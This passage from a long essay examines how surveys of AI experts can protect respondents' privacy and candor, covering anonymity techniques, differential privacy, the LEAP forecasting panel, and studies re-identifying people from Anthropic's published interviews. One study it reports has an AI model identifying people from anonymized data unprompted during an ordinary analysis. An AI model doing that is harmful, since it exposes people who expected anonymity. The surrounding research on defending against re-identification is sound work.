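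Panels create more ways to work out one person's answer by subtraction. Suppose that five people at an organization answer both waves and a sixth joins for the second. A panel study would naturally publish the second-wave mean both for everyone and for those who returned. If the mean is 35% for all six and 30% for the returning five, the newcomer's answer is $6\times35-5\times30=60\%$.

### Hiding in a group of *k*

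One standard safeguard, *k*-anonymity, requires each record in a dataset to have the same quasi-identifiers as at least $k-1$ others. If employer were the only background fact in Bensinger's spreadsheet, the five people in the MIRI group would satisfy it with $k=5$. The spreadsheet also recorded the kind of research each person did, which could split those five people into smaller groups.

*ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues, 2006) illustrates a weakness of the safeguard with a fictitious hospital. The hospital publishes the records of 12 patients in three groups of four, and the patients within each group have the same age band and partial ZIP code. A woman has seen an ambulance collect her neighbor, so she knows he is in the data. From his age and address, she works out which group he is in. All four patients in that group have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without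 knowing which record is his.

All members of a group can often have the same sensitive value even when they have nothing else in common. Machanavajjhala and colleagues considered 60,000 records in groups of five, with a sensitive field that takes one of three values at random. All five members would have the same value in about 1 in 81 groups, which would expose about 740 people.

Colleagues at an AI risk organization are much more alike than that, because people often choose such an employer for its views and then spend years discussing them. Suppose each member of a group of five has an 80% chance of putting the risk above half. All five will do so in about a third of such groups ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). In the MIRI group, for example, everyone answered at least 60% on question 2.

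Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, *ℓ*-diversity, which requires the sensitive values in every group to be well represented. In its simplest version, each group must contain at least $\ell$ different values. The rule works better for diagnoses than for probabilities. If a group's answers are 60, 65, 70, 90 and 95%, it has five different values, but a reader who knows that a colleague is in the group still learns that the colleague thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

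Outsiders can also combine the data with what they already know. In the hospital example, a reader who knows that a disease is rare in part of the population can rule out one of two possible diagnoses. AI experts' views on risk are easier to guess than most people's diagnoses. Before the survey results appeared, one reader of *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* guessed that MIRI staff would average 40% on question 1 and everyone else 7%. Both guesses were too low, but MIRI staff did have the higher average. An unusually high or low estimate is therefore a clue to where someone works, so a blank employer field protects people less than it seems to.

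### Suppression and coarser categories

A survey team can refuse to publish results for groups below some minimum size, such as ten people. This is called suppression. It has to cover more than the small group, however. Suppose that Bensinger had withheld the MIRI average on question 2 but published all the others. A reader could multiply each average by the number of people behind it and subtract:

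$$\frac{44\times40.1-22\times27.8-17\times44.6}{5}\approx79\%.$$

The true figure was 80%. To prevent this, he would have had to withhold a second group's average as well, or the overall one.

Another option is to merge groups until each is large enough. The hospital in the example did this by replacing exact ages with bands and removing the last digits of ZIP codes. Bensinger could have merged all 27 people who named an employer into one group with an average of 37%. But he ran the survey partly because he suspected the organizations disagreed, and the merged figure would have hidden the largest disagreement he found.

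The 2020 survey asked which kinds of catastrophe were most likely. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about technical failures. The differences were about 10% versus 15%. In a sample of 75, a difference that small is hard to tell from chance, so combining the fields would lose little information.

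A survey team can also restrict who sees the data. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published an abbreviated version of their results and offered the full version to people who explained why they wanted it. This means fewer people might look for a colleague in the data, although figures can still reach other readers, as the range on Astral Codex Ten did.

### Adding noise to the averages

Suppression rules and minimum group sizes depend on guesses about what outsiders know. Differential privacy avoids those guesses by limiting how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Imagine two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one person's answer. A publication method $M$, which includes some randomness, is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

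$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=1$, changing one person's answer can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If a reader knows everyone else's answers and thinks a colleague is equally likely to have answered 10% or 60%, the published result can raise her confidence in either answer to at most 73%. The four colleagues who pool their answers face the same limit.

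To achieve this for an average, the survey team adds random noise before publishing it. The usual choice is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale is the largest amount by which one person could move the average, divided by $\varepsilon$. If answers lie between 0 and 1 and the number of respondents, $n$, is public, one person can move the average by at most $1/n$. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is $\sqrt{2}$ times its scale, so here it is

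$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{n\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, the standard deviation of the noise is about 3 percentage points for Bensinger's 44 respondents and 28 for the five from MIRI. Three points is tolerable because it is slightly less than the sampling error of the average, which would be nearly 4 points if estimates had a standard deviation of 25. But 28 points makes the smaller group's average almost useless. If the true average were 80%, the published figure would exceed 100% about 18% of the time.

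The comparison between employers would also be less reliable. MIRI staff averaged 52 points more than the 22 people who named other organizations, but the noise in that difference would have a standard deviation of 29 points, so even a gap this large would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Every further result uses up some of the protection, because the $\varepsilon$ values of separate results about the same people add up. To publish averages for both of his questions with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, Bensinger could give each question 0.5, which would double the noise to 6 points for the whole sample and 57 for the MIRI group. A panel has the same problem with every new wave. And none of this protects anyone if the team also publishes the individual rows, or if a respondent's main worry is the team itself, which sees the answers before it adds the noise. (Respondents can add noise themselves,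 but that takes a different method.)

When a panel survey is used to measure change, adding noise once to the average change is more efficient than adding it separately to each wave's average. An individual's change can range from −1 to 1, so the standard deviation of the noise is $2\sqrt{2}/(n\varepsilon)$. For 44 people this is 6 points, compared with 9 for the difference between two separately protected averages at the same total $\varepsilon$.

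The table shows how this affects the minimum detectable change, in percentage points. The calculations again use an assumed standard deviation of 20 points for the estimates and an assumed correlation of 0.6 between a person's answers in two waves.

| Linked people | Without noise | With noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 7.6 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

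With 1,000 people the noise hardly matters, because it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A panel of 44 would lose most of its ability to detect change. Treating every change of more than 50 points as exactly 50 would restore some of that ability, because it would halve the noise and lower the minimum detectable change to about 12 points. However, the average would then understate the largest changes of mind.

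## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, in which 339 experts completed at least one survey. That is about seven times the size of the group of 49 that Zhang and colleagues followed from 2016 to 2019. The panel consisted of 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists.

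The institute sends the panel, known as LEAP, five or six questions roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years. Panelists forecast, for example, what share of US electricity AI will use in 2030, and explain each forecast in writing. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, as do 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

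Experts earn $166.67 per survey, or $2,000 for a full year. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, so the pay is about $227 an hour. If all 339 experts answered every survey, the institute would pay them about $680,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to help create the panel.

### What the institute knows and what it publishes

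LEAP cannot be anonymous, because the institute chose whom to invite and pays those who answer. Panelists state their main employer when they enroll. The institute also has data on their age, gender, continent, education, years of experience and ties to effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, which has long supported work on AI risk. The institute must keep forecasts linked to the people who made them for years, because it gives prizes for accuracy and some questions will have no answer until 2030 or 2040.

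Murphy and colleagues describe recruitment, payment and scoring in detail, but not what the institute promised panelists about privacy. Panelists presumably agreed to some terms, but no consent form seems to be public, so it is unclear which staff can see names next to answers, whether codes replace the names, and how long the institute keeps the records.

The paper's description of the panel gives no names, and it credits quotations only to "one expert" or "another". The institute publishes summary figures in monthly reports and an online forecast explorer. It hopes to add some of the written reasons behind high and low forecasts, using "privacy-preserving" methods that it has not yet specified. It also has not documented whether outside researchers can obtain individual answers. The written reasons may be harder to protect than the numbers, because people can sometimes be recognized from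 what they write. Experts wrote over 460,000 words in three waves, or about 1,360 each.

An outsider could also reconstruct much of the invitation list. The institute invited the 200 most-cited AI authors in a public database, the members of a public panel of economists, and everyone on *TIME*'s 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI. Twelve of the 173 people on the *TIME* lists joined, so a person picked at random from those lists has only a 7% chance of being a panelist. One superforecaster revealed his own participation by mentioning in an online comment that he had misread a question.

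### Who joined

| | Initial invitees | First-wave respondents | Respondents after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of top AI labs | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| People with ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Residents of North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |

These shares imply that lab staff were about 40% as likely to join as other people, and that people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely. Both figures are approximate because the respondents include people the institute invited later or other invitees recommended. The institute also defined ties to effective altruism broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or whose employer has received money from the movement.

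Lab staff may have stayed away because they feared someone would recognize their answers, but response was low across the whole industry. Of 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's full list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 8% to 11% in each of the other three fields. The list included people at companies such as Waymo and Databricks, who probably have less reason to worry about a survey on AI progress. Lab staff may have been busy, or $2,000 a year may have meant less to them than to a think tank researcher.

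Inside knowledge is another possible reason. Several panelists skip questions because they have insider information, and a lab employee who expected to skip many questions might not enroll. Language or location may also have mattered, since the leading labs on the institute's list included Alibaba and DeepSeek, and North Americans were more likely to join than others.

Part of the shortfall in lab staff may reflect the enthusiasm of people with ties to effective altruism. Their share rose from 14% to 28%, so everyone else's had to fall from 86% to 72%. If lab staff had been as willing to join as other people without those ties, this alone would have reduced lab staff's share from 18% to about 15%. The institute could test the role of fear by randomly giving some invitees a stronger privacy guarantee and comparing how many lab staff joined in each group.

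### What reweighting can correct

To correct for the uneven response, the institute gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. If it adjusted only for lab employment, each lab employee would count as $18/8=2.25$ people and everyone else as $82/92\approx0.89$. In practice, it adjusts for several characteristics through raking, which changes the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them roughly match. The weighting reduces precision somewhat. Even adjusting only for lab employment would make 339 answers about as informative as 300 equally weighted ones.

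Reweighting hardly changed the results. It works well if the lab staff who joined the panel resemble those who did not, and if they report what they believe. If they distort their answers, reweighting can make the average less accurate.

Suppose that everyone believes a risk is 20%, but lab staff report 12%. When lab staff are 8% of respondents, the average is

$$0.08\times12+0.92\times20\approx19.4\%.$$

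Raising their share to the correct 18% lowers the average to 18.6%, which is further from the truth. Reweighting corrects the mix of people but also gives more weight to the shaded answers.

Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of industry staff and those of other experts. This is weak evidence that lab staff are candid about risk, because the first three waves asked about topics such as self-driving taxis, drug sales and mathematics, where people have little reason to misstate their views.

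A breakdown by company would not help much either. Twenty of the 76 industry respondents work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, an average of four at each. If estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the smallest detectable difference between two groups of four is about 40 points. Publishing a mean for each company would also let three colleagues at a company with four respondents pool their answers and work out the fourth. The institute reports results only for industry as a whole, which protects these respondents and loses very little information.

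### Paying for honest forecasts

The institute rewards accuracy using scoring rules. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is $b$ and reports $r$ has an expected score of

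$$b(1-r)^2+(1-b)r^2=(r-b)^2+b(1-b).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is $r=b$. A scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy is called proper. The institute also uses proper rules for forecasts of quantities. For instance, panelists often give a value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. The penalty for setting that value too high is three times the penalty for setting it too low by the same amount.

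Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which proper scoring rules made forecasts more accurate. But the incentive is a weak remedy for candor bias. A person who believes 20% and reports 12% worsens her expected score by $0.08^2=0.0064$. If a full point were worth $100, she would lose 64 cents, too little to matter to someone worried about her job. The institute has not yet published the full formula that converts scores into prizes. As Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, large prizes for the few best forecasters could even encourage exaggeration, because an extreme forecast has a better chance of coming first.

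For human extinction, the incentive fails completely. Nobody would be left to pay or collect a prize if it happened, so forecasters can expect a score only if it does not. The expected penalty is then

$$(1-b)r^2,$$

which is smallest at $r=0$, whatever the forecaster believes. A survey that paid for accuracy on this question would reward everyone for answering zero. None of the questions in LEAP's first three waves asked about extinction.

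For questions whose answers nobody can check, the institute plans to try scoring people by comparing their answers with those of other participants. One option, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what another group will answer, which may differ from what that group believes. If panelists expect their colleagues to say 12%, answering 12% gives them the best expected score, even if nearly everyone believes 20%.

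### Forecasting what other panelists will say

In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI systems can surpass the best human workers and complete years of research in days, weeks or months. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened by the end of 2030, when asked at that time. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

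The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. After a reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the error, the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained why the two are different. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability $b$. She expects a share $h$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share $f$ to choose it if it does not. Her best prediction of the overall share is

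$$s=bh+(1-b)f.$$

If $h$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%, an answer of 23% means she gives rapid progress a 21% chance. If $f$ is 20%, the same answer means she gives it only a 4% chance. We therefore can't tell from the published figure what experts believed about AI. Some panelists probably also misread the question and gave their own probability, as the superforecaster who commented online did.

The institute corrected its paper, and a comment on its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), confirms that the paper now presents the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. According to titotal, the institute defended the question itself by saying that it can eventually score the answers, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that even a stubborn expert who will always choose "rapid" can usefully predict what others will choose.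 titotal suggested asking panelists for both their own probability and a prediction about the panel.

Asking experts to predict their colleagues' answers might encourage candor, since someone who predicts that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" doesn't reveal her own view. But this also means that researchers can't track what she believes. If her prediction rises from 23% to 30%, she may have changed her mind about AI or about her colleagues.

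### The same people nine months later

In LEAP's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute repeated a first-wave question for the first time. Panelists gave probabilities for how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale from level 5 (comparable to a leading brand of windshield wipers) to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). Level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Each panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities.

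The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the same 264 experts and superforecasters at two points in time. They make up about two-thirds of those who took part in the first three waves, compared with 14% in the 2019 recontact. LEAP's frequent contact and much higher total pay probably help retention, although expert responses still fell by 23% between the first and second waves and another 4% by the third.

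| | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Although the average changes were small, about 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

The rise among experts is probably not due to chance. If individual changes follow a normal distribution, the 26% who moved by more than one level imply a standard deviation of about 0.9. At least 204 of the 264 are experts, because the panel began with only 60 superforecasters. With 204 people, the minimum detectable change is about 0.18 levels, slightly less than the observed 0.20. The number of individuals who really changed their minds is harder to determine, since some would have given different numbers even a week later.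 The institute could measure this by asking a few panelists the same question again after a short time.

These results are a poor measure of AI risk, because a level 10 impact could be wonderful or catastrophic. The institute also offers no accuracy prize for this question, because it considers the question too subjective to resolve. The eighth wave included a question about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that it exists. This wording removes the confusion between probabilities and percentages of people, but the answers still depend on beliefs about the panel as well as beliefs about AI.

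If LEAP begins to track estimates of catastrophic risk, the institute will need to know who has changed jobs to distinguish changes in belief from changes in candor. Murphy and colleagues do not say whether the institute updates a panelist's employer after enrollment. Even if it does, only about 27 of the 339 experts (8%) are lab staff. If a tenth of them changed employers in a year, the comparison would depend on about three people.

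## Researchers re-identified from published interviews

The safeguards described so far protect numbers and background facts. Many expert surveys also collect text, such as the reasons LEAP's panelists write for their forecasts, and AI systems have become good at working out who wrote such text. Much of the evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic, maker of the Claude chatbot, published in December 2025.

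Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about their use of AI at work. The company recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from the sciences, all through websites where people do small paid tasks. It redacted some details and put every transcript online for other researchers. Some of what people said was sensitive. In the general workforce group, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker told no one about using it.

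### From an interview to a paper

Claude asked the scientists to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. Such a description can be enough to find the published paper, which names its authors. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tested this in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One model picked out the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned published work. Another searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each match. Matches for seven interviews received the top rating, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the papers. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

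A matched paper does not always identify the interviewee. Some of the six matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has only one author, but a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a short list of candidates. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review. The model had found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors, and Li thought identification would become likely once the new paper came out.

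Being identified could harm the scientists. Some had admitted lacking confidence in their technical skills or had criticized their collaborators, and others had described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might not allow.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then clarified on the dataset's page that the consent covered raw transcripts. As of January 8, 2026, it had done nothing further.

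Li argued that participants may still have expected anonymity. The script for the general workforce interviews assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process. The scientists were a different group, so the script is weaker evidence of what they expected. But they would have found it hard to follow the advice to leave out identifying information, because the interviewer asked about a specific project and followed up for more details. Someone can agree to publish a transcript without realizing that a description of her dissertation is enough to identify her.

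### Two larger tests

A month later, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to re-identify people from the same interviews in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They used an AI agent, a language model that can plan and carry out its own searches, and gave it profiles of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people. The team rejected two of the names because the transcripts contradicted the person's academic profile, and judged the other nine correct. For the remaining 22 scientists, the agent refused or gave no name. Nine out of 33 is 27%, close to the 25% that Li found among 24.

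The researchers also tested the agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. These users were not trying to hide, so a typical pseudonymous user would be harder to identify.

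*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person, and three to a business. After retrying those 60, the researchers had a named individual for 72 interviews. They ran each search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two of them. Forty-two interviews met this standard, and one more match came from a version of the search that never stated identification as its goal, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the dataset.

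### Why the real rate is unknown

Nobody outside the project has a list of the interviewees, so none of these teams could check its answers. Repeating a search filters out lucky guesses, but if the same details mislead a model every time, it will keep naming the same wrong person. Methods that nobody has tried may also identify other interviewees.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a match. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026), from the same research group, counted 53 identifiable interviews in the same dataset because they also accepted matches to a small set of people, such as one paper's coauthors. The two earlier teams matched 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists.

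Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews so that they would know whom each one was based on. They started with real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. One language model collected facts from those pages, and another wrote an interview that included some of them without giving names. Human judges who tried to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

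The researchers tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five each identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Three models identified 15% to 28% from their training alone, without searching the web. Professors were the easiest to identify because their affiliations, research topics and papers are online. Counting only confident answers, the 15 combinations identified an average of 51% of professors and 6% of actors.

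These figures are too high for the general population because everyone in the sample had chosen to be visible online. But AI experts are much more like the professors than like the average participant in Anthropic's study.

The synthetic test can also make an individual match look more trustworthy than it would be in real data. High-confidence matches from the six strongest combinations were right 89% to 97% of the time, but every interviewee in that test had a public profile. Suppose a model correctly names 60% of the people who can be found online and wrongly names a stranger in 1% of all interviews. If everyone can be found, 98% of the names it gives are right. If only 50 of 1,250 people can be found, it gives 30 right names and about 12 wrong ones, so only 71% are right. Each wrong name may also hurt a stranger, who gets blamed for someone else's opinions.

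### What a comment adds to a survey record

Suppose an expert survey publishes only each respondent's sector and broad seniority band, and 200 people share each combination. One respondent writes that she raised her estimate when her team's method for detecting deceptive AI stopped working on a larger model. If six people worked on that method, her comment narrows the candidates from 200 to six.

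Her comment might be harmless on the day of release because the team has not yet published anything about the method. When the paper appears, perhaps a year later, the comment becomes a clue to her identity, and the survey team cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. A comment can therefore identify a respondent even if the other survey data describe her only in coarse categories.

Linking a respondent's answers across waves makes this worse. If a survey draws new people each time, someone who recognizes a respondent's comment can identify that person's answers from only one wave. In a panel, they can identify every answer under the same code, including those from waves in which the respondent wrote no comments.

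A panelist also has more opportunities to give herself away. If each comment had an independent 5% chance of identifying its author, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx46\%$$

after 12 waves and 84% after 36, the number in three years of monthly surveys. The assumption of independence is crude. An expert who keeps mentioning the same project adds little risk after the first time, while clues that identify nobody separately may do so together. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of more text by matching Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to the same users' comments in smaller ones. With the method set so that 90% of its matches were right, it found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

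Panelists can write more than enough to be at risk of re-identification. The synthetic interviewees used about 800 words each, while LEAP's experts wrote an average of 1,360 over the first three waves. LEAP's questions are about forecasts rather than the respondent's job, which should lower the risk. But only about half of the identifying facts in the synthetic interviews came up in the first answer, where interviewees described their work. The rest were scattered through answers on other subjects.

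Giving each respondent a new code in every wave would not fully prevent linking, because responses can sometimes be matched by their text. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into earlier and later parts, a year apart, and tried to match each earlier part to the same user's later part among 10,000 later profiles. They matched about a third of the users, with 99% of the matches correct. Each part contained at least 100 comments, far more than most survey respondents write, so the rate for a typical panel would probably be much lower.

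Identification can even happen by accident. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents an anonymized file and a second source that contained names. In one set of 20 cases, they asked Claude 4.5 for an ordinary analysis without mentioning identification, and it still identified the right person in 16. An analyst who asks a chatbot to compare survey comments with a list of recent papers could get respondents' names without asking for them.

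### Leaving text out or rewriting it

Removing the comment box eliminates this risk, and a panel can still measure changes in probability estimates without any text. But researchers would lose evidence about why an estimate changed, such as whether the respondent learned something new or read the question differently. A checklist of reasons would preserve some of this information. It should be short, because ten yes-or-no boxes allow 1,024 combinations, and a respondent's pattern of answers could itself become a quasi-identifier.

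Rewriting is a less drastic option. Li and colleagues applied several methods to the 53 interviews they considered identifiable, then had three AI models try to identify the speakers again. They also measured how much useful information survived by checking whether a reader could still connect a person's background with what they had said.

| Treatment of the text | Identified again, out of 53 | Information kept |
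|---|---|---|
| Software that masks names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One AI rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One AI rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated AI rewrites that target eight personal attributes | 10–12 | 66% |
| Targeted rewriting after a search for each person's identifying details | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

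(The ranges in the middle column cover the three models that tried to identify people. The range for information kept covers three versions of the method.)

Masking names did little because an ordinary description of someone's role and project contains few names to mask. Targeted rewriting did much better. It uses a web search to find which details could identify a particular person, then replaces only the passages that contain them. But it lost about a quarter of the information, including connections that a survey analyst might want, such as whether people in one research area tend to give the same reason for worrying. It also offers no formal guarantee against re-identification by a better model.

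Wen and Li found a similar pattern in 143 of their synthetic interviews. Models identified an average of 75% of the speakers from the original text, 62% after name masking, and 46% after masking and paraphrasing. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%, but at least one model still identified the speaker in 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models' responses mentioned the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. False details would also mislead honest readers, so this method is a poor choice for research data.

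Survey teams cannot rely on AI companies to block such searches either. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the average success rate in the same test to 22%, but people who want to identify someone can leave that instruction out. Some of the most successful models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision.

Unlike the researchers who studied Anthropic's interviews, a panel team knows who wrote each comment, so before a release it could try to identify its own respondents and measure exactly how often it succeeds. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid sending the comments to another company. Even if the test identified few people, later models might identify more, so the team would still need to be cautious about publishing text it cannot take back.

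### Separate files and summaries

A survey team could also keep comments in a separate file from the estimates, without the code that links them. Someone who recognized who wrote a comment would then not automatically learn her estimates. No one seems to have tested this in a survey of AI experts, and it works less well when the comment explains a number. A comment such as "I went from 5% to 20%" reveals the estimates and may be enough to find the matching record in the other file. Separating the files also doesn't protect the comment itself, which may be the most sensitive part of the response if it criticizes an employer.

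Separation works better for publication than for storage, because the team can study which reasons accompany a change of mind only if it keeps the link internally.

Releasing only summaries is probably the safest way to publish what respondents wrote. Anthropic has tried a version of this with conversations between Claude and its users. Three outside research institutions designed their own studies and ran them through a tool that reports patterns across many conversations. Anthropic staff checked every group of results by hand for privacy problems before sharing it.

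An expert survey could similarly report that 30 respondents raised their estimates because AI systems had improved faster than they expected. It would need to report only reasons that some minimum number of people gave, since a reason that only one person gave could identify that person even without a direct quotation. Outside researchers would have to trust the team's reading of the comments, unless a few of them could inspect the originals under a confidentiality agreement. Summaries, like added noise, don't hide individual answers from the survey team.

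## What names do to answers: tests with students and central bankers

A survey team can try to re-identify its own respondents to measure how easily others could do so. Candor is harder to measure, because a researcher rarely knows what a respondent really believes. Some researchers have therefore asked about behavior they could check. Others have studied a group of experts who unexpectedly learned that their private discussions would become public.

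### Students who had cheated

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates, some of whom answered anonymously and others under a promise of confidentiality. The researchers had independent information about cheating for 79 of the students. Of those who had cheated, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity.

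The 49-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a small sample. Even with only 15 cheaters in each condition, its standard error would have been about 16 points, a third of the gap.

Suppose 40% of a large class cheated and no innocent student confesses. At these rates, a confidential survey would find that 10% cheated, and an anonymous one would find 30%, which is much closer to the true figure. If cheating then rose to 50%, the two surveys would find 12.5% and 37%. Both would get the proportional increase right but understate the increase in percentage points.

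If a team promised confidentiality in the first wave and anonymity in the second, admissions would triple even if behavior stayed the same. Researchers running a panel therefore have to make the same privacy promise in every wave, or at least test the effect of changing it.

The result is also a problem for panels that link answers through a list of names, because they can offer confidentiality at best, and under confidentiality three-quarters of the cheaters denied cheating. That figure probably doesn't transfer to AI experts. A student who admits cheating to a researcher presumably risks punishment by the university, whereas an expert who thinks catastrophe is 30% likely has broken no rule and is seldom surveyed by her employer.

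Ong and Weiss also told students that a behavior was common or rare, but this made no difference. If the same is true of experts, assuring them that many colleagues give high estimates would encourage candor less than limiting who can see their answers. However, a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

Students' answers to some of the other questions also differed greatly under anonymity and under confidentiality, but the researchers had no independent information to show which answers were truer.

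### Anonymity and carelessness

Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) found in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that complete anonymity can make answers less accurate, because respondents feel less accountable for what they say. This finding challenges a common assumption among researchers that if people admit to more under anonymity, they are being more honest.

This is compatible with Ong and Weiss's result. Anonymity removes a reason to lie but also a reason to answer carefully, and in the totals, a careless respondent's random "yes" looks the same as a truthful admission of cheating.

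Which effect matters more depends partly on how many people have something to hide. The table shows the share of all answers that would be wrong in a hypothetical class. It assumes that, among students who read the question, cheaters admit cheating at the rates Ong and Weiss found and innocent students tell the truth, while careless students answer yes or no at random.

| Students who cheated | Confidential, all careful | Anonymous, all careful | Anonymous, 20% careless |
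|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.6% | 12% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 13% | 20% |

If 20% of students answer carelessly when the survey is anonymous and none do when it is confidential, the confidential survey produces more accurate answers as long as fewer than about 18% of students cheated. Above that, the anonymous survey is more accurate. The 20% is hypothetical, and carelessness may well vary with the length of the survey and how much respondents care about the subject.

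Carelessness can damage a panel's measurement of change more than shading does, because random errors don't cancel out between waves the way a constant bias does. Under the earlier assumptions (a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.6), the minimum detectable change for 100 linked people is 5.0 points. If carelessness adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points to each answer, the minimum rises to 6.4 points, and the panel would need about 160 people to detect a 5.0-point change.

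Respondents can feel accountable without having their names published. It may be enough that someone will read their answers and knows who wrote them, as is the case for LEAP's panelists. But respondents might then try to please that reader, as some of Bensinger's respondents may have done.

### A committee that learned of its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is a small community of experts who meet eight times a year. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff later erased the tapes. Staff did record over the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts.

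Most members found out about the transcripts in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. Chairman Alan Greenspan had told Congress that publishing members' half-formed ideas could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed within weeks to release the old transcripts, five years after each meeting. In 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, which members had expected since late 1993.

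When members made their earlier remarks, they believed that no word-for-word record would survive, but the remarks became public anyway. A survey team that keeps names or linkage codes faces the same risk, because it can keep its promise of confidentiality only if it can resist later pressure to release the file.

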